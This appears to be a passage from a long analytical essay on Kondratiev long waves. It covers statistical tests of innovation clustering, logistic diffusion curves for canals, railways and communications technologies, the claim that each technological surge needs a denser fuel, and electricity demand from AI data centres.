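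Mensch's critics first objected that he drew his list from case studies that were never meant to be a representative sample and that dealt more with inventions than with their commercial use. Later work by Alfred Kleinknecht and Solomos Solomou had a statistical flaw. They divided the record at dates taken from long-wave theory and compared the parts using tests designed for normally distributed data, although annual counts of innovations are small whole numbers and often zero.

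A better starting point is the Poisson distribution, which describes how many events occur in a year when they arrive independently at a given average rate. Its variance equals its mean. Counts that vary more than this are overdispersed, which means the events are bunched to some degree. In *Breaking the waves*, Silverberg and Verspagen (2003) combined earlier lists into a new series and tested several definitions of clustering, after allowing for the long-term rise in the number of innovations. The data supported only the weakest definition, overdispersion. Silverberg reports that tests for regular spacing, and for one cluster setting off another, were all negative, so radical innovations bunch together, but apparently at random.

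De Groot and Franses (2005), in *Cycles in basic innovations*, came to a different conclusion from the same combined list, which covers 1764 to 1976. They tried every cycle length from 1 to 66 years and kept the five that fitted best: 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. In a model with all five, the 13-year and 34-year cycles were not statistically significant. The 61-year cycle had a p-value of 0.0001, low enough to remain significant after a strict correction for having tried 66 lengths. However, p-values of this kind are too small, because the model assumes that the variance equals the mean, which Silverberg and Verspagen had already shown to be false.

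The link between innovation and the Kondratiev wave also reversed. From 1750 to 1850, innovations were scarcest at the wave's low points, contrary to Mensch's theory, but from 1883 they were most common then, as he predicted. De Groot and Franses say that, with only two cycles per century, they cannot tell which pattern will continue.

These counts give every innovation equal weight and record when each first appeared. Freeman and his colleagues criticized Mensch, arguing that when innovations spread mattered more than when they first appeared.

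### Grübler's average diffusion rate

Grübler measured diffusion directly, using 265 S-curves for changes in the United States since 1800, including the spread of literacy, the fall in infant mortality and the adoption of new machines. He and his colleagues had studied 117 of these cases, and the rest came from other published work. For each year, he added up the slopes of all the curves and divided by the number of processes under way. The result is an average speed of diffusion, analogous to the economy's annual growth rate.

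It varied by a factor of two or more, with peaks in 1840, 1912 and 1970 and troughs in 1820, 1875 and 1930. The troughs are 55 years apart, and the peaks are 72 and 58 years apart.

The troughs are evenly spaced, but there are only two gaps between them, and Grübler did not test how often chance would produce the same pattern. He averaged smooth curves, many of which take decades to rise, so the average had to change slowly and some long swings were inevitable. He found that the average rate tended to rise over time, but cautioned that this might partly reflect the larger number of recent cases in his sample.

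Comparing the measures shows a further problem, because their turning points do not line up.

| Measure | Peaks | Troughs |
|---|---|---|
| British wholesale prices (Nakicenovic) | 1810, 1869, 1920 | 1840, 1895, 1945 |
| Major innovations, five cycles combined (de Groot and Franses) | 1814–21, 1883–86, 1934–36 | 1851–53, 1901–04, 1967–73 |
| American diffusion rate (Grübler) | 1840, 1912, 1970 | 1820, 1875, 1930 |

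Innovations take time to spread, so some delay between the measures would be natural, but the delays should stay fairly steady if the measures followed a common wave. But in 1840 American diffusion was at a peak while British prices were in a trough, and by the 1910s both were near a peak. Perez's dates are not consistently aligned with diffusion either. Her railway and steel surges begin near Grübler's troughs, while her oil and computer surges begin near his peaks.

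### What four cycles can show

Two centuries contain only about four 50-year cycles, and the 137 years of world output data contain fewer than three. Using annual figures does not increase the number of cycles. Figures from more countries add little, since wars and depressions affected many of them together. Earlier data are also sparse, with only one year between 1700 and 1870 in the world GDP estimates that Korotayev and Tsirel used.

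Perez's dates give only four intervals between opening events, too few to estimate the length of a surge precisely. The intervals average 50 years, with a standard deviation of about 13. If they are independent draws from a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true average is about 29 to 71 years, and the 95% range for the next single interval is about 2 to 98 years. Even if all her dates are right, they do not rule out an AI surge of 20 or 80 years.

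Even four intervals can be evidence against pure chance. If revolutions arrived independently at a constant average rate, gaps at least as even as Perez's would occur only about 2% of the time. This would be useful evidence if someone had chosen the dates without a theory in mind. It would not establish a fixed cycle, though, because fairly even gaps would also result if each revolution had to run much of its course before investors and workers were free to begin another.

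### The missing clock

In the 1980s the economists Nathan Rosenberg and Claudio Frischtak objected that no mechanism fixes the timing of long waves. A theory that explains why a new technology brings a boom, and why the boom ends when markets fill up, must also explain why the next boom starts after about 50 years rather than 20 or 90. Two decades later, Silverberg still called the 50-year spacing of infrastructure a mystery.

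Two proposed explanations for the length of long waves have different implications for AI. Tessaleno Devezas and James Corredine derived a period of 50 to 60 years from the length of human generations and the rate at which people learn. In simulations by the economist Reiner Franke, the length of the cycle depended on how long the equipment associated with each innovation stayed in use. Generations have not become much shorter, but firms replace computer chips far sooner than railway track, so Franke's mechanism would allow a faster wave.

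Many defenders reply that surges need not be periodic. Schumpeter wrote that nothing in his model implied a constant period, and that the length of a cycle would depend on the innovations behind it and on the industries and financial habits of the time. Freeman and Francisco Louçã likewise describe recurring phases without claiming strict regularity. A simulation by Silverberg and Lehnert gives this view some support. In their model, innovations arrive at random at a constant average rate and spread through investment in new equipment. The simulated economy still develops strong fluctuations of 40 to 60 years, with no fixed period.

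The reply answers the statistical objection, but it also removes the basis for the forecast. If the length of a surge depends on its technologies and institutions, past surges are examples of how long such changes took under other conditions, and their average of 50 years is no particular reason to expect the next one to last as long.

### Are the waves getting shorter?

The Slovak scholar Daniel Šmihula proposed in 2009 that technological progress makes each wave shorter than the last. He dated the modern waves to 1600–1780 (180 years), 1780–1880 (100 years), 1880–1940 (60 years), 1940–1985 (45 years) and 1985–2015 (30 years), followed by a hypothetical sixth from 2015 to 2035 (20 years). If he is right, a fast AI surge would continue an old trend and need no special explanation.

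The shortening comes from Šmihula's choice of dates. He identifies each wave by its most important innovations, and choosing those is a matter of judgement. Recent changes are also easier to divide finely, since people remember them in more detail. Perez's intervals for much of the same history show no steady decline, and her latest complete surge is the longest. Šmihula's pattern also becomes absurd if extended, since his last two waves are each two-thirds as long as the one before, and at that ratio infinitely many waves would be over by 2075.

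Output data only slightly support the idea that long waves are getting shorter. Korotayev and Tsirel suggest that the period may have shortened to about 45 years since the Second World War. In one of their dating schemes, upswings begin in 1895, 1947 and 1992, at intervals of 52 and 45 years. In the other, the last upswing begins in 1984, which reduces the final interval to 37 years. The table of dates in *Which Countries Generate Kondratieff Waves in Global GDP Growth Rate Dynamics*, compiled from many authors, leaves the length even less certain. It puts the start of the fourth wave between 1939 and 1950 and its end between 1984 and 1991, so that wave could have lasted from 34 to 52 years.

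## Growth curves fitted to canals, railways, telecommunications and microelectronics

Grübler estimates that canals in the United States took 31 years to grow from 10% to 90% of their final length, railways took 55 years and surfaced roads took 64, while cars replaced horses in 12. Each estimate covers one technology, so it doesn't depend on whether technologies arrive in waves. The slowest of these four changes took about five times as long as the fastest, so there is no single historical pace to compare with AI's.

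Much of the difference comes from what was spreading. Builders have to lay a network across a whole country, while a household can buy a device in an afternoon. Firms often wait until a machine wears out before replacing it.

### The canal curve and the record

Canals are the simplest case, because they largely created their own market. The curve comes from Grübler (1990), in *The Rise and Fall of Infrastructures*, a study of two centuries of transport. It has a ceiling of about 4,000 miles and a midpoint of 1835. With the growth constant b at 0.142 a year, the logistic equation implies these lengths ten years before and after the midpoint:

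Y(1825) = 4,000 / (1 + exp(0.142 × 10)) ≈ 780 miles

Y(1845) = 4,000 / (1 + exp(−0.142 × 10)) ≈ 3,220 miles

On this curve, Americans built about 61% of the network in those two decades. Growth peaked in 1835 at bK/4, or about 142 miles a year.

The US canal network peaked in 1851, with 4,053 miles in operation. The fitted ceiling is almost exactly right, but the curve reaches only about 3,600 miles in that year, roughly a tenth too few. Canal builders completed the network sooner than a symmetrical curve allows. Railways then took the canals' traffic, and the network shrank quickly. A logistic curve can only level off, so it cannot describe this decline.

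### Networks, devices and substitutions

The table gives 10-to-90 times for several changes in the United States, from two versions of Grübler's essay.

| Change | Kind | 10-to-90 time |
|---|---|---|
| Canals | Network | 31 years |
| Railways | Network | 55 years |
| Surfaced roads | Network | 64 years |
| Cars replacing horses | Substitution | 12 years |
| Cars with catalytic converters replacing cars without them | Substitution | 12 years |
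| Diesel and electric locomotives replacing steam | Substitution | 12 years |
| Newer processes replacing crucible steel | Substitution | Under 20 years |
| Electric arc furnaces gaining a share of steelmaking | Substitution | Nearly 70 years |

Bigger networks took longer to build, but not in proportion to their size. At their greatest extent, railways were roughly ten times as long as canals, and surfaced roads roughly a hundred times, yet each took only about twice as long to build as the canals did, because many places can build at once. Railway construction reached the West Coast some fifty years after it began in the East, so one region could finish its lines well before the country did.

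For a substitution, researchers track the new technology's share of the total, F, which cannot exceed 100%. The logistic equation then becomes

ln(F / (1 − F)) = b(t − tm)

so a logistic substitution appears as a straight line when F/(1 − F) is plotted on a logarithmic scale. Knowing the ceiling in advance makes these estimates more reliable than those for networks.

The three vehicle substitutions all took 12 years, although they happened decades apart. Grübler suggests that this is because horses and cars both have working lives of about ten to twelve years. An owner with a sound car has little reason to scrap it for one with a catalytic converter. Steelworks last much longer than cars, which may partly explain why electric arc furnaces spread so slowly.

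Cars kept spreading long after they had replaced horses, and by the mid-1990s Americans had about 150 million of them. One reason may be that people with faster vehicles travelled further instead of saving the time, so demand for travel grew with its speed. In a time-use survey of twelve countries, which the sociologist Alexander Szalai published in 1972 and Grübler reproduces, people in most places spent an average of about 1 to 1.5 hours a day travelling, whatever transport they had.

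Chatbots run on existing phones and networks, so the canal and railway figures are a poor guide to how quickly people first try one. The figures are more relevant to the data centres and power lines that chatbots need, which companies still have to build.

### The telegraph, the telephone and the computer

The American telegraph grew alongside the railways, so its 10-to-90 time was probably decades too. For later communications, the most useful collection of growth records is in *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026), an Oxford doctoral thesis. The thesis includes 120 records, from medieval monasteries to mobile phones, and leaves out any decline at the end of a record. The table shows the years some of these records cover.

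| Technology | Place | Record | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph | World | 1856–1942 | 87 years |
| Telephone | France | 1889–1985 | 97 years |
| Radio | South Korea | 1948–1999 | 52 years |
| Television | China | 1959–1999 | 41 years |
| Phone subscriptions | World | 1980–2020 | 41 years |
| Personal computer | United States | 1984–2016 | 33 years |
| Internet users | United Kingdom | 1990–2021 | 32 years |
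| Household internet access | United States | 1993–2016 | 24 years |

These lengths include the slow beginning and part of the plateau, so they are longer than 10-to-90 times. Two technologies in the collection, American canals and railways, allow a rough conversion. The collection's record for canals covers 55 years, and Grübler's 10-to-90 time is 31 years. For railways, the figures are 123 and 55 years. In both cases the 10-to-90 time is about half the length of the record.

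Applying that ratio gives about 45 years for the telegraph, 50 for the French telephone, and 20 for worldwide phone subscriptions, which were increasingly for mobile phones after 1980. It gives about 16 years each for the personal computer and British internet use, and about 12 for household internet access in the United States. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and those for recent technologies may be too low because the records include less of the plateau.

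The growth rates that Wagenvoort estimated provide a second check. The thesis uses a slightly lopsided relative of the logistic curve,

dY/dt = bY(1 − (Y/K)^(2/3))

which grows fastest at 46% of the ceiling instead of 50%. For this curve the 10-to-90 time is 5.87/b. The median b for ten information and communication technologies was 0.34 a year, which gives about 17 years. For the other technologies it was 0.21, or about 28 years. However, with only ten cases in the first group, a gap of this size could easily have arisen by chance, and Wagenvoort's tests found no significant difference.

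The microprocessor does not have a comparable adoption curve, because people buy it inside a computer, phone or car. Engineers usually track its progress by the number of transistors on a chip, which doubled about every two years for several decades. This number measures improvement and can rise much faster than use. Between 1971, when Intel introduced its microprocessor, and 2016, when the American data on personal computer adoption end, the number of transistors on a chip doubled more than twenty times, while households were still adopting computers.

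### Has diffusion sped up?

Popular charts of the share of American homes with each technology seem to show adoption speeding up, with steeper lines for the mobile phone and the internet than for the telephone and the electric stove. The American records in Wagenvoort follow the same pattern, covering 130 years for the flush toilet, 90 for the dishwasher and 55 for home air conditioning, compared with 24 for internet access.

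Part of this pattern would appear even if technologies were not spreading any faster. Wagenvoort's collection includes only technologies that had reached at least 80% of their estimated ceiling, and one introduced in 1990 could reach that level by 2020 only if it spread quickly. Suppose that in every generation half of all technologies take 20 years to spread and half take 60. A researcher in 2020 would find both kinds among those introduced in 1900 but only the 20-year kind among those introduced in 1990, so the average would appear to fall from 40 years to 20.

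Household adoption charts have the same weakness, and they also mix different kinds of change. A telephone company had to run a wire to every house, whereas internet providers could start with existing telephone lines and mobile operators could serve a whole neighbourhood from one mast. The steeper curves are partly due to later products using networks that others had built. Those products reached people sooner, but this does not show that the next network will be built any faster.

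Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) measured the adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country, for 15 technologies in 166 countries. The average lag was 45 years, and it was shorter for newer technologies. Lags were often very long in the nineteenth century. Railways reached Albania almost a century after England, and it took close to fifty years for 37 independent states to copy the postage stamp that Britain introduced in 1840.

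A shorter adoption lag means that diffusion starts earlier in poorer or more distant countries, but the lag does not measure how quickly or how far the technology then spreads. According to Grübler, cars spread faster in countries that adopted them later, but reached a lower level of ownership. Americans began to buy cars in large numbers around 1910, the British around 1930 and the Japanese in the 1950s. By the mid-1990s there were almost 600 cars per thousand people in the United States, about 400 in Britain and about 300 in Japan.

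A lower ceiling can itself make diffusion look faster. If two countries each add ten cars per thousand people every year, one with a ceiling of 300 cars per thousand will go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling in 24 years, while one with a ceiling of 600 will take 48.

Despite these signs of acceleration, Grübler concludes that no single technology spreads faster than in the past, other things being equal. His like-for-like cases support this. The vehicle substitutions continued to take 12 years, and canals spread across the United States at about the same rate as Cistercian monasteries had first spread across medieval Europe. Some old changes were also very fast. Grübler's *Technology Diffusion in a Long-Wave Context* reports that the Bessemer process, which made mass production of steel possible, grew to nearly 90% of world steel output between 1860 and 1875.

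But he did not test whether durations varied with date among technologies of the same kind, and his two samples show how hard that test would be.

| Sample | Cases | Mean 10-to-90 time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studied by Grübler and his colleagues | 117 | 57.5 years | 52.5 years |
| The same cases plus others from published work | 265 | 41.0 years | 42.0 years |

In each sample the standard deviation is about as large as the mean. Most cases were fairly quick, most commonly taking 15 to 30 years, but a few took two or three centuries. The two means imply that the 148 added cases averaged about 28 years, half the average of the original group. The larger sample contains more short processes from after the Second World War, which Grübler attributes to better records of recent change. If the choice of cases can change the average this much, a modest historical trend would be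 hard to detect.

Wagenvoort found that later technologies grew faster, with growth rates about 1% higher for each year later that their records began. A technology whose records began a century later would therefore grow about 2.7 times as fast. The trend was similar for information technologies and others, so computing does not appear to be the cause. Wagenvoort warns that the completion rule may exaggerate the trend, since it leaves out recent technologies that are spreading slowly.

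There is good evidence that technologies now reach more countries sooner, and that products that use existing networks can spread within one or two decades. There is much less evidence that comparable changes have become faster. The networks in these records provide none, since railways and roads both took longer than canals.

### Why curves fitted early can mislead

All these durations come from technologies whose growth was complete or nearly so. A curve fitted partway through growth is much less reliable because the ceiling is still unknown. In the example below, two logistic curves both start at 10,000 users and reach 50,000 after eight years, but one has a ceiling of 500,000 users and the other 5 million.

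| Year | Users if the ceiling is 500,000 | Users if the ceiling is 5 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 22,700 | 22,400 |
| 8 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 16 | 188,000 | 242,000 |
| 30 | 461,000 | 2,317,000 |

During the first eight years the curves differ by at most about 2%, which is less than the error in many user counts. By year 30 one is five times as high as the other. The curve with the lower ceiling has a slightly larger b (0.212 against 0.202), which hides the difference in the early data.

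Wagenvoort measured the resulting error by simulating 10,000 technologies, each following a known logistic curve with random noise, and fitting curves to the part an observer would have seen. With only the first 5% of growth visible, even a method designed for this type of noise gave a median estimate of the ceiling of about 40% of the true value. The more common method, non-linear least squares, had a better median of about 70%, but the middle half of its estimates ranged from a fifth of the true ceiling to twenty times it. The downward bias disappeared only when 30% to 40% of the curve was visible.

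One likely reason for the bias is that a few years of slow growth, occurring by chance, look like the start of saturation. The logistic curve fitted to METR's time horizons in 2025 had a ceiling that AI systems passed within months, which is the kind of error these simulations would lead us to expect.

Real ceilings can also rise after growth has levelled off. World steel output grew steadily from 1880 to 1910 and again from 1950 to 1970. Grübler fitted a separate curve to each period, with ceilings of about 100 million and 900 million tons a year. A forecaster in 1920 could have fitted the first curve perfectly and still underestimated the later ceiling by a factor of about nine, because the second rise depended on a much larger car industry and on new producers such as Japan.

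Because the historical record is selected for successes, it looks more regular than the future is likely to be. Wagenvoort began with 1,362 data series and kept 120, after removing duplicates, poor data and anything that had not completed most of an S-curve. When rescaled to the same height and speed, the remaining series lie close to a common shape that accounts for 93% of their variation. This is good evidence that successful technologies grow in similar ways, but we cannot learn from it how many promising ones stalled.

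Data from technologies that have finished growing can still improve a forecast. Wagenvoort used the range of past growth rates to guide new estimates, then tested the method by hiding the later part of each record. Even with 5% of the growth visible, the median forecast error was typically within a factor of two. The forecast for solar power, which is still growing almost exponentially, is much less certain. Its 90% range for world output in 2050 runs from 13 to 470 petawatt-hours a year, a 36-fold difference.

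The measured length of a technology's growth also depends on the start and end dates chosen, even when that growth has finished. American canals took 31 years to grow from 10% to 90% of their ceiling and about 60 years to grow from 1% to 99%. Counting from 1800, when the canal record in Wagenvoort's collection begins, to the peak in 1851 gives 51 years. All three figures are correct, but comparing the 31-year figure with the years since a new technology was invented would make the new one look slow, because the 31 years exclude the early stages, which are all the new technology has gone through so far.

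In principle, researchers can use early data to estimate how fast a technology is spreading long before they can estimate its final size. In the simulations, estimates of b were nearly unbiased even when little of the curve was visible. The two curves in the example have almost the same 10-to-90 time, 20.7 and 21.7 years, despite a tenfold difference in their ceilings. But Wagenvoort cites research by Comin and colleagues which found that many technologies grow faster than exponentially at the beginning. An estimate based on those first years would overstate how fast the technology spreads overall.

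## Energy records and the claim that each era needs a denser source

The claim that each era needs a denser energy source than the one before fits only two of Perez's five surges. If it were true, AI could not transform the economy until engineers had built a great deal of something like nuclear power, which would probably take decades.

The reasoning is sensible within limits. A vehicle has to carry its fuel, so a fuel that holds more energy per kilogram lets it travel further or carry more. Coal-fired aeroplanes would hardly have been practical. In the strongest version of the claim, engineers eventually run out of new kinds of machine to build with one fuel, and growth slows until they master a denser one.

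### Hall, Thompson and Ray

The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall comes closest to this position in *Where Is My Flying Car?*. He says that energy use per American rose by 2% a year from George Washington's presidency to Jimmy Carter's, then stopped rising in the 1970s. Forecasters of the 1950s and 1960s expected flying cars because they assumed the growth would continue. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* summarises the argument that the failure to switch to nuclear power caused energy use to flatten, which in turn caused the economic stagnation.

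American energy use per head did level off. Thompson (2012), in *Energy, K-Waves, Lead Economies, and Their Interpretation/Implications*, puts it at 227 million British thermal units (BTU) in 1950, 333 million in 1975 and 344 million in 1980, after which it stayed flat until 2005. The two centuries of steady 2% annual growth before that are harder to believe. Projecting back from 1975 at that rate gives about 8.5 million BTU per person in 1790, the energy in just over half a tonne of dry firewood, which is very little for a year of cooking and heating on open fires. The Roots of Progress' *Progress, stagnation, and flying cars*, a review of Hall's book, gives the same trend as about 7% a year in total energy use. Population growth of about 2% a year would explain less than half of the difference between the two rates. The curve may measure useful work rather than fuel burned, in which case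 better engines account for part of the rise.

William Thompson, a political scientist, connects long waves with new engines as well as new fuels. He takes his chronology from the energy scholar Vaclav Smil: stationary steam engines from 1775, steam locomotives and ships from 1830, steam turbines and internal combustion engines from 1882, and gas turbines from 1945. The last three dates are two to eight years from the peaks in Mensch's counts of innovations. Coal appears in all four periods, so engines changed more regularly than fuels did.

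Thompson also expects each leading economy to reach a higher "free energy rate density" than the one before. This measure, from the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson, is the energy that flows through a structure each second, divided by the structure's mass. In watts per kilogram, Chaisson's figures are about 2 for an animal, 15 for a human brain and 50 for a modern society. The measure does not depend on the density of the fuel, since a society can raise its score by burning more of the same coal. Thompson allows that the shifts to coal and oil may have been important in the history of long waves without being necessary to every wave.

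In *Innovation and Long-Term Economic Growth*, the British economist George Ray (1980) made an earlier and more modest version of the argument. He linked the first upswing to water power and early coal use, the second to coal, the third to coal, electricity and early oil, and the post-war one to oil and gas. He emphasised abundance rather than density. In 1870 wood still supplied about three-quarters of the energy used in the United States. Coal, which seemed endless, then replaced this severely limited fuel and allowed Americans to make enough iron and steel for a continental railway network.

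Ray used this pattern to make a forecast that proved wrong. Writing after the oil shocks, he expected energy to lead the next upswing, followed by food, the environment and social institutions. He thought the main changes would happen in those fields, with the microprocessor as a necessary tool. Instead, computing and telecommunications became the leading industries of the following decades, while the world kept burning the same fuels.

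### Denser, cheaper and more plentiful energy

These arguments concern three quantities that can change independently: the energy in a kilogram or litre of fuel, the price of a unit of energy, and the total amount of energy a society uses. In Thompson's figures, British energy use per head rose almost sixfold between 1800 and 1900. Coal was the main fuel throughout, so most of the rise came from burning more of it. Hall's curve also measures the amount of energy used. Americans could have stayed on that curve after the 1970s by burning more coal, without a denser fuel.

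Price can also fall without a change in density, for example when miners reach a better seam or a railway cuts the cost of delivery. In Perez's theory, key inputs must be cheap and plentiful but need not be dense.

The table compares the fuels themselves. The figures by mass come from the World Nuclear Association's *Heat Values of Various Fuels*, an industry source. Those by volume come from Forest Research's *Typical calorific values of fuels*, except the one for uranium, which assumes solid metal at 19 tonnes per cubic metre. A megajoule (MJ) is a million joules and a gigajoule (GJ) is a billion.

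| Fuel | Energy by mass (MJ/kg) | Energy by volume (GJ/m³) |
|---|---|---|
| Firewood | 16 (dry) | 5.2–7.4 (stacked logs) |
| Hard coal | About 25 | 23–26 (house coal), 36 (anthracite) |
| Oil | 42–47 (crude) | 36 (heating oil) |
| Natural gas | 42–55 | 0.035 (at ordinary pressure) |
| Natural uranium, ordinary reactor | 500,000 | About 9.5 million |

Coal holds about 1.6 times as much energy by mass as wood, and oil holds about 1.6 times as much as coal. The United Nations' *Standard Net Calorific Values of Energy Products* gives almost the same ratio for the second step, with oil at 42.3 GJ a tonne and coal at 25.8. By volume, coal holds three to five times as much energy as stacked firewood, but heating oil holds no more than anthracite, the densest coal.

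Energy sources rank differently by power density because it depends on how much ground they use. The next table gives rough calculations for typical conditions, using the coal heat values above and Forest Research's figure of 19 GJ a tonne for oven-dry wood.

| Source | Assumptions | Power density |
|---|---|---|
| Managed woodland | 10 tonnes of dry wood per hectare a year | 0.6 W/m² of heat |
| Solar farm | Average sunlight of 200 W/m², panels 20% efficient and covering a third of the site | 13 W/m² of electricity |
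| Coal mine | Seam 2 metres thick, land out of use for 30 years | 70 W/m² of heat |
| Nuclear reactor | 1 gigawatt on 2 km², running 90% of the time | 450 W/m² of electricity |

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If the mining company restored the land after ten years instead of thirty, the figure for coal would triple. The reactor figure also excludes the land used to mine uranium. Even so, the reactor's advantage over coal per unit of land is far smaller than its 20,000-fold advantage in energy per unit of fuel mass. A solar farm uses no fuel, so a claim about fuel density does not apply to it.

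### The claim surge by surge

| Surge | Main source of energy | Denser than the source before? |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution and canals | Water power for mills, horses for canal boats | No |
| Steam and railways | Coal | Yes, about 1.6 times firewood by mass |
| Steel and electricity | Coal, increasingly used to make electricity | No, mostly the same fuel |
| Oil, cars and mass production | Oil | Yes, about 1.6 times coal by mass |
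| Microelectronics and telecommunications | The existing mix, used as electricity | No new primary fuel |

The first surge is a clear counterexample. A kilogram of water that falls ten metres releases about 98 joules, while a kilogram of dry firewood holds 16 million. Arkwright's water-powered mills therefore used an energy source about 160,000 times less dense than firewood. Canal horses ate hay and oats, which hold roughly as much energy per kilogram as wood.

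British factory owners were also slow to move to the denser source. According to *Long Waves of Fossil Development*, an essay that draws on the Marxist economist Ernest Mandel, steam engines were fully developed and familiar to manufacturers by the mid-1780s but overtook water power only after the crash of 1825. Water was almost free, but it was available only along rivers and failed when they were low. Owners could put a steam engine in a town and run it at any hour, and the essay argues that they used steam-driven machines to defeat rebellious workers. Historians may dispute that motive, but the delay of about forty years suggests that density alone was not enough to make owners switch. Density was still part of steam's appeal, because it made coal easier to move and store.

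Ray points out that electricity brought another kind of gain by freeing factories from the shafts and belts that had carried power from a central engine to each machine. The electricity could come from coal or falling water. Norway's hydroelectric output rose eightfold between 1900 and 1905, and by 1910 the country made 20% of the world's carbide, an industrial chemical. An industry at the front of the steel and electricity surge thus ran on water power, as Arkwright's mill had.

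Oil is the best case for the claim. Winston Churchill, as head of the Admiralty, began to move the British navy from coal to oil in 1911. The new fuel allowed smaller boilers and left more room for crew and munitions. Visualizing Energy's *Fuel energy density* reports that ships could travel twice as far. Cars and aircraft benefited too, because they also carry their fuel.

The computer surge is hard to explain for anyone who ties long waves to fuel. Hall says that money and talent moved into computing because energy was not a major constraint there. The Roots of Progress likewise describes computing as the only technological revolution of the past half-century, and the only one that needed no more power than 1970s technology could provide. This may help explain why aircraft improved less than computers, but it also means that a technological revolution can happen without a denser fuel, which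 is the point in dispute.

*Long Waves of Fossil Development* offers a different explanation, which its author calls a crude hypothesis. Computers and telecommunications let companies coordinate factories across the world, so manufacturing moved to countries with cheaper labour, above all China, where coal supplied most of the additional energy. On this account, the computer surge did depend on much more energy, but from a fuel less dense than oil. American energy use could stay flat partly because other countries had begun to make goods that Americans bought.

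### Why uranium led no surge

Nuclear fission gave engineers by far the largest increase in energy density in history. Hall says that uranium costs roughly the same to dig up as coal and yields a million times as much energy. The World Nuclear Association's figures roughly support that ratio for fast reactors, which use most of the uranium, but few exist. In an ordinary reactor the ratio is about 20,000. That is still more than 10,000 times the gain from wood to coal, yet nuclear plants supply only about 9% of the world's electricity, and no new surge formed around them.

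One reason is that a power station stays in one place. The navy gained from oil because every ship had to carry its fuel, and nuclear submarines also gain from uranium because they can run for years without refuelling. A household on the grid gets the same electricity from uranium as from coal. Compact fuel saves the plant's owner money on transport and storage, but most of the cost of nuclear electricity comes from building the reactor.

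Hall replies that regulation and public hostility made reactors expensive. He may be right about part of the cost, and cheaper reactors might have led to industries that nobody has seen. But this defence makes the claim difficult to test, because faster growth after people adopt a denser fuel would support it, and so would slower growth after they reject one.

Natural gas raises a smaller difficulty. It is denser than oil by mass, but at ordinary pressure it holds about a thousandth as much energy per cubic metre as heating oil. This hardly matters in a pipeline, but a car needs a heavy pressurised tank to carry it. Hydrogen is a more extreme case, with three times the energy of petrol by mass and about 1/3,500 by volume, according to Visualizing Energy. This helps to explain why so few vehicles use it.

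### Fuel substitution curves and their forecasts

The Italian physicist Cesare Marchetti and Nakicenovic tracked the history of energy through each fuel's share of the total. Their model needs no measure of density and extends the logistic substitution curve from two technologies to several fuels competing at once.

With three or more fuels, the shares cannot all follow logistic curves, because they have to add up to 100%. The model therefore treats the fuels in order of age. The oldest are in decline and the newest are growing, and both groups follow logistic curves. One fuel between them is near its peak and takes whatever share remains:

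F(middle fuel) = 1 − (sum of all the other shares)

For example, suppose coal starts at 30% with b = −0.05 a year, gas starts at 15% with b = 0.05, and oil takes the rest.

| Year | Coal | Oil | Gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 55% | 15% |
| 25 | 11% | 51% | 38% |
| 50 | 3% | 28% | 68% |

In the model, oil starts to lose share because gas is gaining share faster than coal is losing it, without any assumption about oil itself. The model fitted world energy use well from the mid-nineteenth century to the early 1970s. Researchers at the institute near Vienna where Marchetti and Nakicenovic worked used this apparent stability as part of the basis for a fifty-year energy outlook.

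Their forecast curves implied that coal would fade almost to nothing in the early decades of this century and that gas would replace oil as the leading fuel. Instead, coal supplied about a quarter of the world's primary energy in the early 2020s, about the same share as in the 1970s, and oil still supplied more than either coal or gas. A table that Thompson reproduces from Nakicenovic's 1991 work lists gas and nuclear power among the dominant systems of 1980 to 2060, alongside aircraft, telecommunications and information. The list was more accurate about information than about energy. The table also includes artificial intelligence among the technologies expected to emerge in that period.

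The model failed because it assumes that a fuel in decline keeps declining. China's industrial growth reversed coal's decline, which nobody could have predicted by fitting a curve to the earlier shares. A fuel's share can also fall while its use grows. *Long Waves of Fossil Development* observes that no wave has yet displaced any fossil fuel, because each new fuel added to the old ones. Nakicenovic had a similar problem with air travel in 1988. His logistic curve left room for less than one further doubling, but passenger traffic had grown about fivefold by 2019.

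These failures weaken the idea that energy systems follow a schedule that could set the pace for AI. The next shift may even be towards a more dilute source. John Mathews, a management scholar who builds on Perez's work, argues that renewable energy could carry a new surge because its price is falling, its supply is almost unlimited and most industries can use it. *Long Waves of Fossil Development* questions whether an economy used to power on demand could easily depend on sun and wind, which vary with place and weather. A denser fuel is only one possible answer to these problems of reliability and location, and large grids and storage are others.

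### Electricity for AI

The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025, a rise of 17%. The 2025 figure equals a constant 55 gigawatts, roughly the output of sixty large reactors. These totals include ordinary websites, storage and business software, so AI accounts for only part of them. In 2025 the agency projected that data centres would use about 945 TWh in 2030, or just under 3% of world electricity. Their use would have to grow by about 14% a year from the 2025 level to reach that figure.

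The agency estimated that coal supplied about 30% of data centres' electricity in the middle of the decade, renewables 27%, gas 26% and nuclear power 15%. AI therefore already runs largely on the fuels of earlier surges.

Fuel supply is unlikely to be the limit. Generating 485 TWh at 33% efficiency would take about 210 million tonnes of coal or 10,500 tonnes of natural uranium, based on the World Nuclear Association's heat values. That is a little over 2% of the coal mined worldwide each year. The uranium would weigh 20,000 times less than the coal, but a data centre would receive the same electricity from either fuel.

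Packing computers more densely does not require a denser fuel, though discussions of AI's energy needs sometimes confuse the two kinds of density. Engineers have packed chips closer together so that they can exchange data faster, and a rack of Nvidia's AI processors, which takes up less than a square metre of floor, can now draw about 120 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 10 for a traditional server rack. The denser rack needs thicker cables and liquid cooling. Based on the solar figures above, about 9,000 square metres of solar farm would supply its average demand, although it would also need storage or another source at night.

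By the same calculation, a one-gigawatt data centre would need about 75 square kilometres of solar farm, or about two square kilometres for a reactor site. Power density can therefore matter to a company that wants to generate electricity next to its data centre. It matters much less if transmission lines can bring the power from elsewhere, so the grid is the more likely constraint.

### How long new power takes to build

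A company can usually build a data centre in two to three years. The International Energy Agency puts the time for a new transmission line in advanced economies at four to eight years, so the building may be ready well before its power supply. New power projects are also slow to connect. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the typical American project completed in 2023 took nearly five years from requesting a grid connection to commercial operation, up from less than two years in 2008.

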